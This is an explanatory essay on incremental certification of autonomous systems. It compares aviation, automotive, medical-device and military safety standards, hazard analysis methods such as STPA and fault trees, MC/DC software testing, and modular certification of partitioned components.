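# Incremental Certification of Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems, from Aircraft, Cars and Medical Devices to Armed Systems

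## What certification is and what makes it incremental

Certification is a formal finding by an accountable body that a system meets stated requirements for a stated use. An aviation authority makes such a finding when it approves an airliner's design, and an American carmaker makes one when it declares that a new model meets the federal safety standards. Incremental certification splits the finding into steps, each covering a part of the machine, a function or a permitted use, and the applicant submits separate evidence for each step. Civil regulators have decades of practice with aircraft, cars and medical devices. A newer problem is whether their methods could also work for armed machines that steer, search or choose targets by themselves.

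*Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Fisher, Mascardi and colleagues, 2020) defines certification more narrowly, requiring the finding to come from an independent body that checks the system against regulations. It also describes certification as a legal rather than a scientific assessment. A certificate records that somebody with authority looked at the evidence and accepted it. Requiring independence would exclude American carmakers, which certify their own products, and would fit badly with defence ministries, which buy and use the weapons they approve. The word "accountable" covers independent bodies, carmakers and ministries. Fisher and colleagues use "regulations" to mean the rules and laws that an authority lays down, and "standards" to mean documents, usually from panels of experts, that explain how an applicant can show compliance.

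### The working vocabulary

A hypothetical delivery drone weighs 30 kilograms when loaded and carries parcels from a depot to people's gardens. Its specification requires it to stop descending within half a metre once anything moves underneath. Verification checks whether the drone meets that specification, so engineers pull a dummy under it a few hundred times and measure how far it descends before stopping. Validation checks whether the specification fits the real need. The engineers might find that half a metre is too much when a toddler runs out, or that the rule doesn't account for washing lines. A drone can therefore pass verification and fail validation. The US Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) suggests that this risk is considerable, because requirements for autonomous behaviour are often incomplete, inconsistent or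 impossible to test.

A hazard is a system state that can lead to harm in some plausible circumstances. A drone that loses track of its height is in a hazardous state even over an empty field, where the worst outcome is a broken drone. Safety engineers study hazards as well as accidents because designers can control how often the drone loses its height reading, but not who is standing below it.

The operating domain is the set of conditions (place, weather, speed, traffic, task) in which a system is approved to operate. For the drone, it might be daylight, light wind and farmland. Flights in those conditions give only weak evidence of how the drone would perform over a rainy street at night, so a buyer would learn very little from a certificate that didn't specify a domain.

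An automated system carries out fixed responses to conditions that its designers listed in advance. An autonomous system, as Fisher and colleagues define it, makes its own decisions and acts on them without outside supervision or control. The line between the two is blurry. Even a thermostat makes decisions, though Fisher and colleagues consider it too simple to be usefully described in terms of goals and beliefs. The Department of Defense guidebook draws the line at complexity. It excludes "automatic systems without complex rules" but covers machines that run on elaborate hand-written rules as well as machines that learn from data. For a certifier, the practical difference is whether testers can check every situation. They can do so for a parcel hatch that opens at a fixed height, but for a drone that picks its own drop spot they have to test a sample and argue from it, because no two gardens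 are alike.

### Armed machines that are not autonomous weapons

Under US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), a weapon system is autonomous if it can choose and attack targets by itself after someone has switched it on. Weapons that operators can monitor and override also count. If a weapon is meant to engage only individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected, the directive instead classes it as semi-autonomous.

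A fire-and-forget missile homes in on its target with no help from the crew after launch, and some versions lock on only in flight. The Department of Defense still classes it as semi-autonomous, provided crews follow procedures that maximize the chance that only the target they chose is in view when the missile's seeker switches on.

The Altius 600 and 700 drones, made by the American defence company Anduril, come closer to being autonomous weapon systems. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) reports that they can recognise and track targets and coordinate an attack as a group. It also cites a 2023 interview with Anduril's chief executive, according to which an operator makes the final decision once an Altius has found a possible target. The missile and the drones are all armed autonomous systems, in the sense that they carry weapons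 and perform some functions autonomously, but none of them counts as an autonomous weapon system as long as people use them in this way.

The Altius is the less certain example. The Pentagon defines an autonomous weapon by what it can do and a semi-autonomous one by what it is for. A drone that could carry out a whole attack alone, but is never permitted to, arguably fits both definitions. For certification, this seems to mean that a new operating procedure could change the category of a weapon already in service without any change to its code. The definitions may also change. President Trump ordered an updated directive in June 2026, according to AP's *Trump calls for military to accelerate use of AI while protecting Americans* (2026), and Just Security gives the deadline as 90 days.

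### Who has to prove what

Civil regulators classify a machine by its type and treat its autonomy as a feature. Borson and Xu (2022), in *A Path Dependent Approach for Characterizing the Legal Governance of Autonomous Systems*, compared the rules for aircraft, motor vehicles and medical devices in the United States and Europe. They argue that regulators will continue to treat a self-driving car as a car and diagnostic software as a medical device, regardless of the technology the two share. If Borson and Xu are right, the burden of proof for an autonomous machine depends heavily on which set of rules applies to it.

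An aircraft's design must be approved before the aircraft enters service, and the burden of proof lies with the applicant. In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) writes airworthiness standards and issues a type certificate for the overall design, a production certificate for the manufacturing process and an airworthiness certificate for each individual aircraft. Some standards are as specific as the diameter of a control cable. Others set a goal without prescribing how to meet it. For example, the maker of an engine control system must verify its software by a method that the FAA has approved and that suits how critical the function is. The European Union's aviation agency works in much the same way. The FAA has extended this approach to drones. When Borson and Xu wrote, it had no provision for truly autonomous flight and required a remote pilot who could take over.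 Its draft criteria for drones above 25 kilograms, a class that would include the parcel drone, started from those for piloted aircraft.

American carmakers work under self-certification. The Department of Transportation publishes safety standards with repeatable tests for matters such as crash protection and rear-view cameras, and the manufacturer certifies that its cars comply. No official has to approve a model before it goes on sale. The manufacturer needs grounds for certifying its cars, but anyone who disputes the certification, whether the government or an injured driver in court, has to make the case afterwards. Manufacturers have nothing to certify where no standard exists, and in 2022 Borson and Xu found only voluntary federal guidance on automated driving. Lawsuits fill part of that gap, but slowly, since a manufacturer may learn that its design was unreasonable only by losing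 one. Europe instead uses type approval, in which the manufacturer must satisfy a national authority that each model meets common safety standards before selling it. Most of these standards come from a United Nations commission.

Requirements for medical devices depend on the risk they pose. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) requires little from makers of surgical gloves, but makers of implants must show with clinical data that the device is safe and effective before selling it. A new device faces the strictest requirements by default. Its maker can qualify for lighter ones by showing that it is substantially equivalent to a device on the market before 1976. A new type of device can take the "de novo" route, in which special controls, such as extra data before sale or surveillance after it, must give reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness. IDx-DR, a program trained to find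 diabetic eye disease in images, took that route, and the FDA required verification and validation of its software as well as performance tests. In Europe, makers of low-risk devices certify the devices themselves, while an accredited organisation, called a notified body, judges whether riskier devices conform. In both systems the applicant carries the burden of proof, and the amount of proof required depends on the risk class. The equivalence route is already a modest form of incremental approval, because it lets a maker rely on the record of an earlier product.

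By Borson and Xu's logic, certification of an armed drone would follow the practices of weapons procurement rather than those of the FAA. Under those practices in the United States, with some exceptions, a military service that wants an autonomous weapon must satisfy senior Pentagon officials before developing it and again before fielding it. A method borrowed from civil aviation would have to fit into that process.

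### By component, by function, by permitted use

The word "incremental" has three senses, and an approval can be incremental in one of them and not in the others.

Certification *by component* divides the machine into parts. The drone's battery maker tests the battery alone against a battery specification, and the flight computer's maker does the same for the computer. If the authority accepts both sets of evidence, the drone's builder can use the same flight computer in its next model without proving everything about it again. But testing parts separately can miss problems that appear only when they are put together. A compass that passed every bench test may give false headings when mounted beside the motors, and neither the compass maker nor the motor maker had any reason to test for that.

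Certification *by function* extends approval as the machine takes on new functions. Suppose the authority first approves the drone to fly a planned route while a remote pilot watches. A year later the company wants the drone to avoid other aircraft without the pilot's help, and later still to choose where in the garden to lower the parcel, possibly with the same hardware. Fisher and colleagues separate the *level* of autonomy, which is roughly how little human supervision a system needs, from its *scope*, which is how much it does. They compare a vacuum cleaner that only crosses a room and avoids obstacles with one that also schedules its own cleaning, which has the greater scope. Designers often trade level against scope, since a wider scope can include tasks that the machine cannot manage alone. An authority considering a new function therefore has to set both the level and the scope. It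 might let the drone avoid aircraft with nobody watching but still require a pilot to confirm every drop. It also has to re-examine older evidence, because a camera that can pick out an aircraft against the sky may not pick out a cat on a lawn.

Certification *by permitted use* widens a machine's operating domain without changing the machine. For example, a drone may first be allowed to fly over farmland in daylight, then over villages, and finally over city streets at night, all with the same software. European drone rules have a somewhat similar structure. Borson and Xu describe three categories, "open", "specific" and "certified", which depend on the aircraft's mass and the operation's risk, including how close the aircraft comes to people. Operators in the open category generally need no authorisation, and those in the other two do. A motor failure that would only destroy the drone over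 a wheat field could kill a child over a playground, so a regulator must require a lower failure rate there, even though the motor fails no more often.

Real changes tend to involve more than one of these. If the company fits a better night camera so that it can deliver after dark, it adds both a new component and a new use. The software that picks the drop spot also now works from different images, which puts the evidence for an already approved function in doubt. An application that described only the new camera would omit the new use and the effect on that function.

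In its 2025 guidebook for testers, the US Department of Defense recommends task-based certification, in which a system is approved for named tasks, and for more tasks as it demonstrates them. The stated reason is that this permits "incremental certification as the system matures, mirroring the graded certifications common in human training". Here "incremental" has mostly the functional sense, with some of the permitted-use sense, because the early approvals are for limited operations. The guidebook is advice and does not require anyone to certify systems this way.

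The comparison with people is only partly sound. An American pilot has to know the airspace rules, complete a set amount of training and show proficiency in the make and model of aircraft. The instructor sees a small number of flights and infers how the pilot will behave on thousands of others. That inference relies on what instructors know about people in general, for instance that someone who lands well in one crosswind can handle a slightly different one. Nobody has comparable background knowledge about new software, and the Department of Defense concedes in the same guidebook that "black box" components leave performance in untested scenarios unknown. A machine's first licence therefore probably needs much more explicit evidence than a person's about the limits of its competence.

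Armed systems also face opponents who try to make them fail. Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 lists jamming, spoofing and decoys as causes of failure, along with coding errors and human mistakes, while civil regulators mostly deal with machines that nobody is trying to defeat. The question is which of the methods used to establish trust in aircraft, cars and medical devices could support step-by-step approval of armed autonomous systems, and which depend on conditions that don't exist on a battlefield.

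## How the severity of a failure sets the evidence required

When civil regulators approve a machine in parts, they decide how much evidence each part needs mostly by the harm its failure could do. An airliner's seat-back screens may run more code than its rudder, but the rudder's maker has to provide far more evidence because only a rudder failure could bring the aircraft down. Engineers use hazard analysis to assign each component an assurance level, the grade that sets how much evidence it needs.

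### From a list of functions to an assurance level

The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024) describes one accepted way to do the analysis for airliners. Analysts begin by listing what the aircraft and each of its systems must do, whatever the design. One entry might be "slow the wheels when the pilot brakes".

They then ask how each function can fail. The brakes may not work at all, work on one side only, or come on when they shouldn't, and in each case the crew may or may not be warned.

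Next, analysts rate the harm for each phase of flight. Unwanted braking is a nuisance at the gate but could be fatal during takeoff if it happens after V1, the speed beyond which the crew can no longer safely stop on the runway. Analysts also have to rate combinations of failures, because several minor ones can together cause a catastrophe.

The severity rating sets a limit on how often the failure may happen. In a typical example from Leveson's *Applying Systems Thinking to Safety Requirements*, unwanted braking of all wheels after V1 must happen fewer than five times in a billion flights. If the average flight lasts five hours, that is one per billion flight hours, the FAA's limit for catastrophic failures.

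Engineers then check whether the design can meet the target. In a failure modes and effects analysis, they start from a part and trace what happens when it breaks. In a fault tree, they start from the accident and work back to the combinations of failures that could cause it. Suppose the accident needs two failures, one of which can go unnoticed. If there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the unnoticed failure is already present, the other may occur no more than about once in a million flight hours, because the two probabilities multiply to one in a billion per flight hour. Multiplying them is valid only if the failures are independent. If an applicant can't show that they are, the FAA counts them as a single failure, and it doesn't allow any single failure to be catastrophic, however rare.

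Finally, analysts assign an assurance level to each part. Software needs one because it does not wear out at a measurable rate, as a valve does. A faulty program goes wrong whenever the triggering conditions arise, and testers cannot try every state of a complex system. The FAA therefore accepts "development assurance", which is planned work to find and correct mistakes in the requirements, design and code. The severity of a failure determines how rigorous that work must be. Because the level describes the work and is not a measured probability, nobody can infer that a program developed to the highest level fails once in a billion hours, and testing could not practically show it.

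The software levels come from DO-178C, a standard that the FAA recognises. Its "objectives" are things the developer has to demonstrate, for example that the code meets its requirements.

| Worst effect of the failure | Limit per flight hour | Software level | Objectives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic: two or more deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | 1 in 1 billion | A | 71 |
| Hazardous: serious or fatal injury to a few people, or a crew too overloaded to rely on | 1 in 10 million | B | 69 |
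| Major: much smaller safety margins, possibly injuries | 1 in 100,000 | C | 62 |
| Minor: slight extra workload or some discomfort | 1 in 1,000 (no calculation needed) | D | 26 |
| No effect on safety | None | E | 0 |

Levels A and B have almost the same number of objectives but differ more in how many need independent checking. Someone other than the author must verify 30 objectives at level A, 18 at level B and two at level D. Higher levels also require more thorough testing of the code.

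### Where one in a billion came from

British regulators worked out the figure for Concorde and the airworthiness rules that followed it. As the FAA tells it, they put the rate of severe accidents in the 1960s at about one per million flight hours, and roughly estimated that a tenth of these came from hazards in the design of aircraft systems. A new aircraft should therefore have such an accident less than once in 10 million hours. Adding up every catastrophic failure to check that total proved impractical, so the regulators assumed that an aircraft had no more than a hundred of them and gave each an equal share:

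1/1,000,000 × 1/10 ÷ 100 = 1/1,000,000,000 per flight hour.

The FAA adopted the approach in 1982. It has kept the numbers because aircraft designed to meet both them and the single-failure rule have had an acceptable record in service. That record is a better argument for the figure than its derivation, which rests on two rough estimates and a round number. A design with 500 possible catastrophic failures, each exactly at the limit, would have five times the risk allowed by the original budget.

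The limit is also less cautious than it sounds. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year for 30 years, will fly 90 million hours. One type of failure at the limit has roughly a 9% chance of happening in that time, and a hundred such types would cause about nine accidents. The FAA says that its values are not accident-rate goals, and that meeting the number isn't enough if experience shows that the failure can happen.

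The International Federation of Airworthiness gives the same arithmetic and reports that the European aviation agency plans to apply the limit to electric air taxis carrying passengers over congested areas. If an air taxi had only 20 possible types of catastrophic failure, the limit would hold the whole aircraft to one catastrophic accident in 50 million hours, a stricter standard than Concorde's.

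### Cars, medical software and weapons

Carmakers use ISO 26262, which Fisher and colleagues describe as an adaptation of IEC 61508, a general standard for the safety of electronic systems. Analysts score each hazardous event on three factors:

- Severity runs from S1 (light or moderate injuries) to S3 (injuries that people may not survive).
- Exposure runs from E1 (very rare driving situations) to E4 (situations that make up more than a tenth of driving time).
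- Controllability runs from C1 (almost any driver can avoid the harm) to C3 (fewer than nine in ten can).

The scores determine an Automotive Safety Integrity Level from A to D, with D the strictest. Adding the three scores reproduces the standard's table: 10 gives D, 9 gives C, 8 gives B and 7 gives A. For totals below 7, ordinary quality management is enough. Higher levels call for stricter design and test methods and more independent assessment. Level D also sets a target of less than one random hardware failure per 100 million hours.

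Car certification differs from aviation mainly in how it treats exposure. A carmaker can get a lower level for a failure that is dangerous only on rare occasions, whereas the FAA usually has applicants assume that the aircraft will encounter the conditions it was designed for, such as landing in very poor visibility.

Under IEC 62304, the medical software standard, software is in class A if it cannot cause injury, class B if it could cause a non-serious injury and class C if it could cause serious injury or death. To assign a class, analysts assume that the software will fail, but they may count protection outside it, such as a mechanical stop. Developers in every class must plan the work, write down requirements, test the complete software and track problems. Class B adds an architecture and tests of units and their integration, and class C adds a detailed design for each unit. These classes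 are separate from the risk classes that determine how a regulator reviews the whole device.

US weapons programmes use *MIL-STD-882E*, a 2012 standard that added software safety practices to the military's older hazard methods. The standard doesn't use failure rates for software because software reliability "cannot be estimated in the same manner as hardware," as quoted by LDRA, a maker of software-testing tools. Instead, analysts combine the severity of a failure with the control the software has over hardware to get a criticality index, where 1 is the strictest level.

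| Software's control over the hardware | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous: nobody and nothing else can step in to prevent the harm | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Semi-autonomous: an operator or independent safeguard has time to step in | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Redundant: another controller must complete the command, or independent backups guard against it | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
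| Influential: the software only informs an operator's decisions | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| No safety impact | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

At index 1, engineers analyse the requirements, architecture, design and code, and run in-depth safety tests. At index 2 they can skip the code analysis, and at index 3 they can skip the design analysis as well. Index 4 requires only safety tests. If a programme does not do the index 1 work, the hazard counts as high risk, but a sufficiently senior official can still accept that risk. An airliner manufacturer has no equivalent way to avoid the level A requirements.

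The terms "catastrophic" and "autonomous" can mislead. A failure is "catastrophic" here if it causes one death or a loss of $10 million, whereas the FAA uses the term for at least two deaths. A system is "autonomous" if nobody could stop it in time, whether or not it chooses targets. An airbag controller would therefore qualify, but a drone that picks its own targets might count as semi-autonomous if an operator has time to abort.

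### One failure on four scales

Suppose software orders an actuator to full force when nobody wants it to.

Suppose a faulty command applies all of an airliner's brakes just after V1, the speed above which the crew can no longer safely abort the takeoff. This failure is classed as catastrophic, so the software must meet level A, the strictest assurance level. The probability of the failure must not exceed one in a billion per flight hour, and no single fault may cause it.

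In a car, the command causes hard braking on a motorway with a lorry close behind. Analysts would probably choose S3, E4 and C3, which gives level D. If they expected the occupants to survive, they would choose S2 instead, which lowers the level to C.

The motor of a hospital syringe pump empties a full dose of morphine into a patient. The pump's software is class C unless something outside the software, such as a separate flow limiter, would prevent serious harm.

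Suppose the turret on an uncrewed armed vehicle swings round at full force while a soldier is loading it. A single death is enough to make this failure catastrophic. The soldier has no time to react, so the software counts as autonomous, which at this severity gives it index 1. An independent interlock that cuts the power in time would make the software semi-autonomous, but the index would still be 1. To reach index 2, the designers would need a further safeguard, such as a second controller that has to complete every turret command.

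All four commands get the top grade, though different arguments would lower it. An army that bought the car's brake controller could not automatically keep its civilian rating, because a convoy may spend most of its time in situations that are rare on public roads.

Severity ratings also depend on assumptions about how people will respond. In aviation, the FAA considers it infeasible to assign a probability to crew error. If a warning is recognisable and the response isn't too much work, the analysis may assume that the pilots respond correctly. The Boeing 737 MAX had software that could push the nose down because of one faulty sensor. Boeing rated unwanted activation in normal flight as only "major" because it expected pilots to recognise and counter it. Two 737 MAX crashes killed 346 people. The FAA's 2024 guidance puts more emphasis on documenting pilots' response times, as Congress instructed.

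### Accidents in which nothing breaks

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), argues that this approach treats safety as preventing failures. Analysts look for chains of part failures and add backups or safety margins to interrupt them. But accidents also happen when every part works as its designers intended.

Thomas (2018) gives the example of a Lufthansa Airbus A320 that crashed at Warsaw in 1993. An aircraft must not deploy its spoilers or reverse its engines in the air, so the software first checked for signs that it had landed, including a load of 6.3 tons on the landing gear. The A320 touched down on a wet runway with too little weight on its wheels, which slid over the water. The software treated it as still flying, and reverse thrust was unavailable for nine seconds, by which time the aircraft was 1,525 metres down the 2,800-metre runway. Two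 people died. The software had worked as its designers specified, and Airbus later cut the threshold to 2 tons.

Leveson's alternative is System-Theoretic Process Analysis, or STPA. It has the same goal as older methods, according to Leveson (2013), in *STPA Primer*, namely to find the scenarios that lead to losses, but it assumes that accidents come from inadequate control. Leveson and Thomas (2018), in *STPA Handbook*, give four steps, which would apply to the Warsaw landing as follows:

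1. Analysts name the losses and hazards. Here the hazard is an aircraft that cannot slow down in the runway available.
2. They draw the control structure: who or what commands what, and which feedback comes back. The pilots command reverse thrust, the software permits or blocks it, and sensors on the landing gear report load and wheel speed.
3. They look for unsafe control actions. A command can be dangerous if it is missing, if it comes in the wrong situation, if it comes too early or too late, or if it lasts too long or stops too soon. Blocking reverse thrust after touchdown is unsafe.
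4. They ask why a controller would do that. One answer is that its internal model of the aircraft is wrong: the software registers "airborne" because the gear is lightly loaded and the wheels aren't turning, although every sensor reading is accurate.

The fourth step produces a new requirement that the software recognise a light touchdown on a wet runway. A fault tree built only from broken parts would not include this case. The same questions apply to the unwanted brake command in the car, which a system with no broken parts might issue because its radar detected a metal sign above the road.

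### How well STPA does, and what its critics reply

An MIT team applied STPA to the wheel brake example in ARP 4761, the aerospace industry's guide to safety assessment. *A comparison of STPA and ARP 4761* (Fabre, 2014) quotes the team's conclusion that STPA found hazards the standard process had omitted, particularly in software, human factors and operations.

*Evaluation of System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) for Improving Aviation Safety* (Thomas and Van Houdt, 2024) reports a broader trial. About 20 FAA specialists and colleagues from NASA and other aviation bodies applied STPA to real systems that had already gone through the standard process. The organisers then revealed problems that had emerged in operation. The participants had found real flaws that the earlier teams missed, and most believed that STPA would have caught the 737 MAX problems more reliably than current practice.

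The test against problems that participants didn't know about is good evidence that STPA finds them. The judgement about the 737 MAX is much weaker evidence because it is an opinion about a famous accident. Thomas co-wrote the STPA handbook and nobody ran a full certification project, which further limits the evidence. Participants also said that a company has little reason to show regulators a method that finds more problems with its own product.

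Defenders of failure-based analysis have several replies. Ladkin (2014), in *A comparison of STPA and ARP 4761*, concedes most of the criticism. He cites an Airbus A330 that pitched without command near Learmonth, Australia, in 2008, injuring people on board, after its flight-control software accepted false data from a faulty unit. The usual methods had not identified that possibility. But he is wary of generalising too far from one reworked example. A common retort to such papers is that anyone can improve a technique on a single chosen example. Ladkin thinks it more reasonable to conclude that if many papers show the usual methods missing things, engineers who rely on those methods very likely risk missing things too. Reworked examples have also exposed gaps in STPA. In 2010 the computer scientist Daniel Jackson used a software-modelling tool to reanalyse an example from Leveson's own book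 and found things that STPA had not. One of Ladkin's colleagues then found things that Jackson seemed to have missed.

Ladkin would rather improve the existing methods than have engineers learn a new model of accidents. Fault trees and failure modes analyses have no reliable way to check that they are complete, and he thinks that adding one would alone help a great deal. Bozzano, Cimatti and colleagues, a team from Boeing and an Italian research institute, took a related approach in *Contract-based design and safety analysis of an aircraft wheel brake system* (2015), where they redid a wheel brake analysis with mathematical methods. The advantage of STPA may also depend on the system. Engineers who applied both STPA and failure modes analysis to a car's collision-avoidance system got similar results from the two.

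Failure-based analysis also estimates how likely a failure is, which STPA does not. An STPA study can identify a dangerous command, but it can't show that two valves will fail together less than once in a billion hours. And the FAA's process already requires applicants to consider mistakes in requirements and design, so Warsaw is arguably a case of doing that badly. I find this last reply only partly convincing, because requiring applicants to consider mistakes doesn't give them a method for finding them.

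The two approaches are compatible, and the MIT team said software developers would still need the verification work in DO-178C. The Department of Defense lists STPA in its 2025 guidebook as a way to plan tests of autonomous systems. A weapons programme could therefore use *MIL-STD-882E* to decide how closely to examine its software, and STPA to decide which situations to examine it in.

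## Testing components and combining their evidence

Once a hazard analysis has determined how much evidence a component needs, engineers produce much of that evidence by testing. They start with the smallest pieces of software and work up to the whole aircraft. Faults take less work to find in a small piece, but some arise only when the pieces are combined.

### From the desk to the runway

An airliner's ground spoilers are panels that rise from the wings after landing to reduce lift. Under a simplified, hypothetical rule, the software may open them if both main landing gears carry weight or if the wheels are spinning fast.

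In a unit test, a programmer runs this routine on an ordinary computer, feeds it made-up values and compares its answers with the rule. The test catches an "or" typed in place of an "and", or a wrong threshold. It can't reveal that the routine reads loads in kilograms while another routine sends them in pounds, because the tester supplies the loads. Software integration tests run the routines together and expose the mismatch.

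Testers then load the program onto the actual flight computer, which may be too slow. The compiler, which translates source code into machine instructions, may also have added instructions that no earlier test exercised. *A Practical Tutorial on Modified Condition/Decision Coverage* (Hayhurst, Veerhusen and colleagues, 2001) cites an estimate that tests covering every statement of logic-heavy source code might cover 75% or less of the machine code.

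In hardware-in-the-loop simulation, engineers connect the flight computer to a simulated aircraft. The computer's commands change the simulated flight, which changes the sensor readings the computer receives. In this simulation, the engineers discover that the spoiler rule is dangerous. An aircraft's wheels keep spinning for a while after takeoff, so the software would let the spoilers open during the climb. Earlier tests missed this because they only checked that the software followed the rule. The engineers change the rule so that wheel spin counts only if the wheels have spun up since the crew last lowered the gear.

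A simulation is only as accurate as its model of the aircraft. Ground tests on the real aircraft might show that the hydraulic pump can't raise the spoilers quickly while it is also working the brakes. Engineers also use ground tests to cause failures deliberately. *Development and Flight Test Experiences With a Flight-Crucial Digital Control System* (Mackall, 1988) describes an experimental F-16 fighter with three redundant computer channels. The specification called for checking reliability by analysis alone. Mackall considers fault trees and similar methods sufficient for simple hardware without backups, but not for redundant systems run by software, so the programme added extensive tests of deliberate failures.

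Flight tests add real air, a flexing airframe and wet runways, but they cover few conditions, and no crew would open the spoilers in a climb as a test. Ishmael and Regenie, writing about the same F-16, say its control system was hard to test partly because it could be in so many states.

### Tracing requirements to code and tests

DO-178C requires developers to trace every requirement to the code that implements it and the tests that check it. They break a high-level requirement, such as "the spoilers shall not open in flight", into low-level requirements precise enough to program from. An auditor can follow the links forwards to find requirements that nobody programmed or tested, and backwards to find code that doesn't implement any requirement, such as a leftover maintenance mode that lets someone open the spoilers from a laptop.

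Testers write tests from the requirements, then measure how much of the code those tests ran. The tutorial by Hayhurst and colleagues advises against starting from the code, because testers who do tend to take its output as the right answer and won't notice a requirement that nobody programmed. If the measurement finds code that no test ran, developers have to work out whether they missed a test, missed a requirement or left in code that shouldn't be there. The tutorial covers the previous edition, DO-178B, but DO-178C kept the coverage levels described here.

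The coverage rule depends on the assurance level. At level C, the tests must run every statement. At level B, every decision in the code must also come out both true and false. Running every statement is a weak check. Hayhurst and colleagues give a short program in which one set of inputs runs every line but gives the same result if the programmer mistakenly types "or" instead of "and".

Level A adds modified condition/decision coverage, or MC/DC. A condition is a single true-or-false item, such as "the left gear carries weight", and a decision is the whole formula. The tests must show that each condition can change the decision by itself. The revised spoiler rule has the form "(A and B) or C", and four tests are enough:

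| Test | A: left gear loaded | B: right gear loaded | C: wheels spun up | Spoilers may open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TTF | True | True | False | True |
| FTF | False | True | False | False |
| TFF | True | False | False | False |
| TFT | True | False | True | True |

TTF and FTF differ only in A but give different outcomes, so A has an independent effect. TTF and TFF show the same for B, and TFF and TFT show it for C. Trying every combination would take eight tests. In general, a decision with *n* independent inputs has 2ⁿ combinations, while MC/DC usually needs at least *n* + 1 tests.

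For most code, exhaustive testing takes only slightly more tests than modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC). Hayhurst and colleagues reproduce a count of about 20,000 logical expressions in five level A aircraft units, of which 81% had only one condition, but two had 36 or more. With 36 inputs, exhaustive testing would take about 69 billion tests, or nearly 22 years at a hundred tests a second, while MC/DC could take as few as 37 tests.

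The shorter list can miss mistakes. If the programmer misplaces the brackets and writes "A and (B or C)", all four tests still give the right answers and satisfy MC/DC for the faulty formula. But if the aircraft lands in a crosswind on its right wheels alone, the spoilers stay shut. A fifth test, FTT, would expose the error. The coverage rule doesn't require this test, though a careful tester might well include it because the requirement makes wheel spin sufficient by itself.

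MC/DC can also miss incorrect numerical thresholds. If a function should switch on above an altitude of 2,500, tests at 25 and 32,000 satisfy MC/DC, but they would also pass if the programmer had typed almost any other threshold between those values. Hayhurst and colleagues recommend testing just below the threshold, at it and just above it.

Hayhurst and Veerhusen report in *A Practical Approach to Modified Condition/Decision Coverage* that many developers surveyed found MC/DC difficult and its cost exorbitant. Because MC/DC can miss errors, it is more useful as a check on how thorough requirements-based tests are than as evidence that software is correct.

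### Approving parts for reuse

All this work is expensive, so manufacturers want to reuse the results. Airliners traditionally had a separate computer for each function, such as the autopilot. Physical separation kept faults from spreading but required duplicate equipment. In integrated modular avionics, several functions share one computer.

Programs can safely share a computer only if a fault in one can't disturb another. If the cabin-temperature program gets stuck in an endless loop on the computer that also runs the spoilers, it might tie up the processor, overwrite the spoiler program's memory or flood the shared data bus. With partitioning, the platform prevents this by giving each program its own memory and fixed time slots, and by taking the processor back when a slot ends. The platform has to enforce these limits because a failed program may not stay within them.

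Partitioning lets developers verify each function once, independently, and only as rigorously as the consequences of its failure require. Advanced Technology Center's *A High Assurance Partitioned Development Environment* (2003) describes this as the aim of incremental certification. Without partitioning, developers would have to develop the cabin-temperature program to the same standard as the program that controls the spoilers.

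The platform's maker therefore needs strong evidence that the partitions hold. Many platforms follow ARINC 653, a standard for how partitioned programs use the operating system. Rapita Systems, which sells software-testing tools, points out that compliance doesn't show that the partitioning is robust. DO-297 offers guidance on that evidence. Under it, applicants can seek acceptance of the platform, then of each program, then of the programs running together and finally of the installation in the aircraft.

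The FAA also allows evidence for a reusable software component, such as an operating system, to be accepted in one aircraft project and used in later ones. Each new applicant still has to complete any outstanding work and show that the component suits the new aircraft. Medical regulators have a comparable arrangement for insulin pumps and glucose monitors that work together.

Car suppliers often design a part before they know which car it will go into. ISO 26262 calls such a part a "safety element out of context". The supplier assumes what the car will require of the part, including an integrity level, and develops it accordingly. The carmaker must then check the assumptions against the real car.

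Some assumptions are easy to overlook. Adler and Klaes (2022), in *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems*, give the example of an infrared camera that detects workers near a machine. The camera relies on workers being detectably warm, so a factory might have to restrict what they wear. Checking that the camera's plug and data format fit the machine would not reveal this restriction.

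### When approvals of parts add up

John Rushby, a computer scientist at the research institute SRI International, argues in *Modular Certification* (2001) that it is infeasible, as a general approach, for an authority to approve a part once and never examine it again. His example is Concorde's tyres. Engineers had specified how the tyres should carry weight, shed water and pass heat to the aircraft, but these specifications did not cover a tyre disintegrating and piercing the fuel tanks in the wing. The same hazard might not exist on another aircraft, and the only way to find out is to examine the tyre and the aircraft together.

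He thought a narrower version could work for programs that share a computer on a given aircraft. It uses assume-guarantee reasoning, in which each component has a contract stating what it assumes and what it guarantees if those assumptions hold. Rockwell Collins' *Compositional Reasoning for Architectural Models* (2016) gives a contract for a car's speed controller. If the target speed is at least 0 and less than 150, the controller guarantees that the car won't exceed a constant target and that its speed will change by less than 2 from one step to the next.

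Engineers could analyse an aircraft's thrust reverser using assumptions about the engine controller, and the controller using assumptions about the reverser. They then have to show that each component satisfies the assumptions made about it. This reasoning is circular and can be unsound, so they need a rule that logicians have proved valid.

Contracts for normal operation are enough to show that components work together. Certification also has to show that nothing goes badly wrong when some of them fail. Rushby therefore adds contracts for abnormal operation, which set out what a component will still deliver after a fault. Engineers have to show three things about each component:

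- It performs its own function safely under every combination of faults that the analysis allows for.
- It always delivers at least one of its normal or abnormal guarantees.
- Its failure doesn't set off a chain of worsening failures.

For the last of these, Rushby ranks guarantees by how degraded they are, with normal operation at level 0, and ranks internal faults in the same way. If a component has a fault at level 1, and all its neighbours deliver level 1 or better, it must also deliver level 1 or better. Suppose the engine controller loses a sensor and begins sending rough estimates, which is a level 1 guarantee. The reverser may then fall to level 1 and respond more slowly. It must not fall to level 2 and send the controller nothing, because the controller might then degrade further.

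The scheme also depends on partitioning, since contracts can't be relied on if a failed program can corrupt another program's memory. Rushby advises against letting one component wait for another to reply, because it may wait forever if the other has failed.

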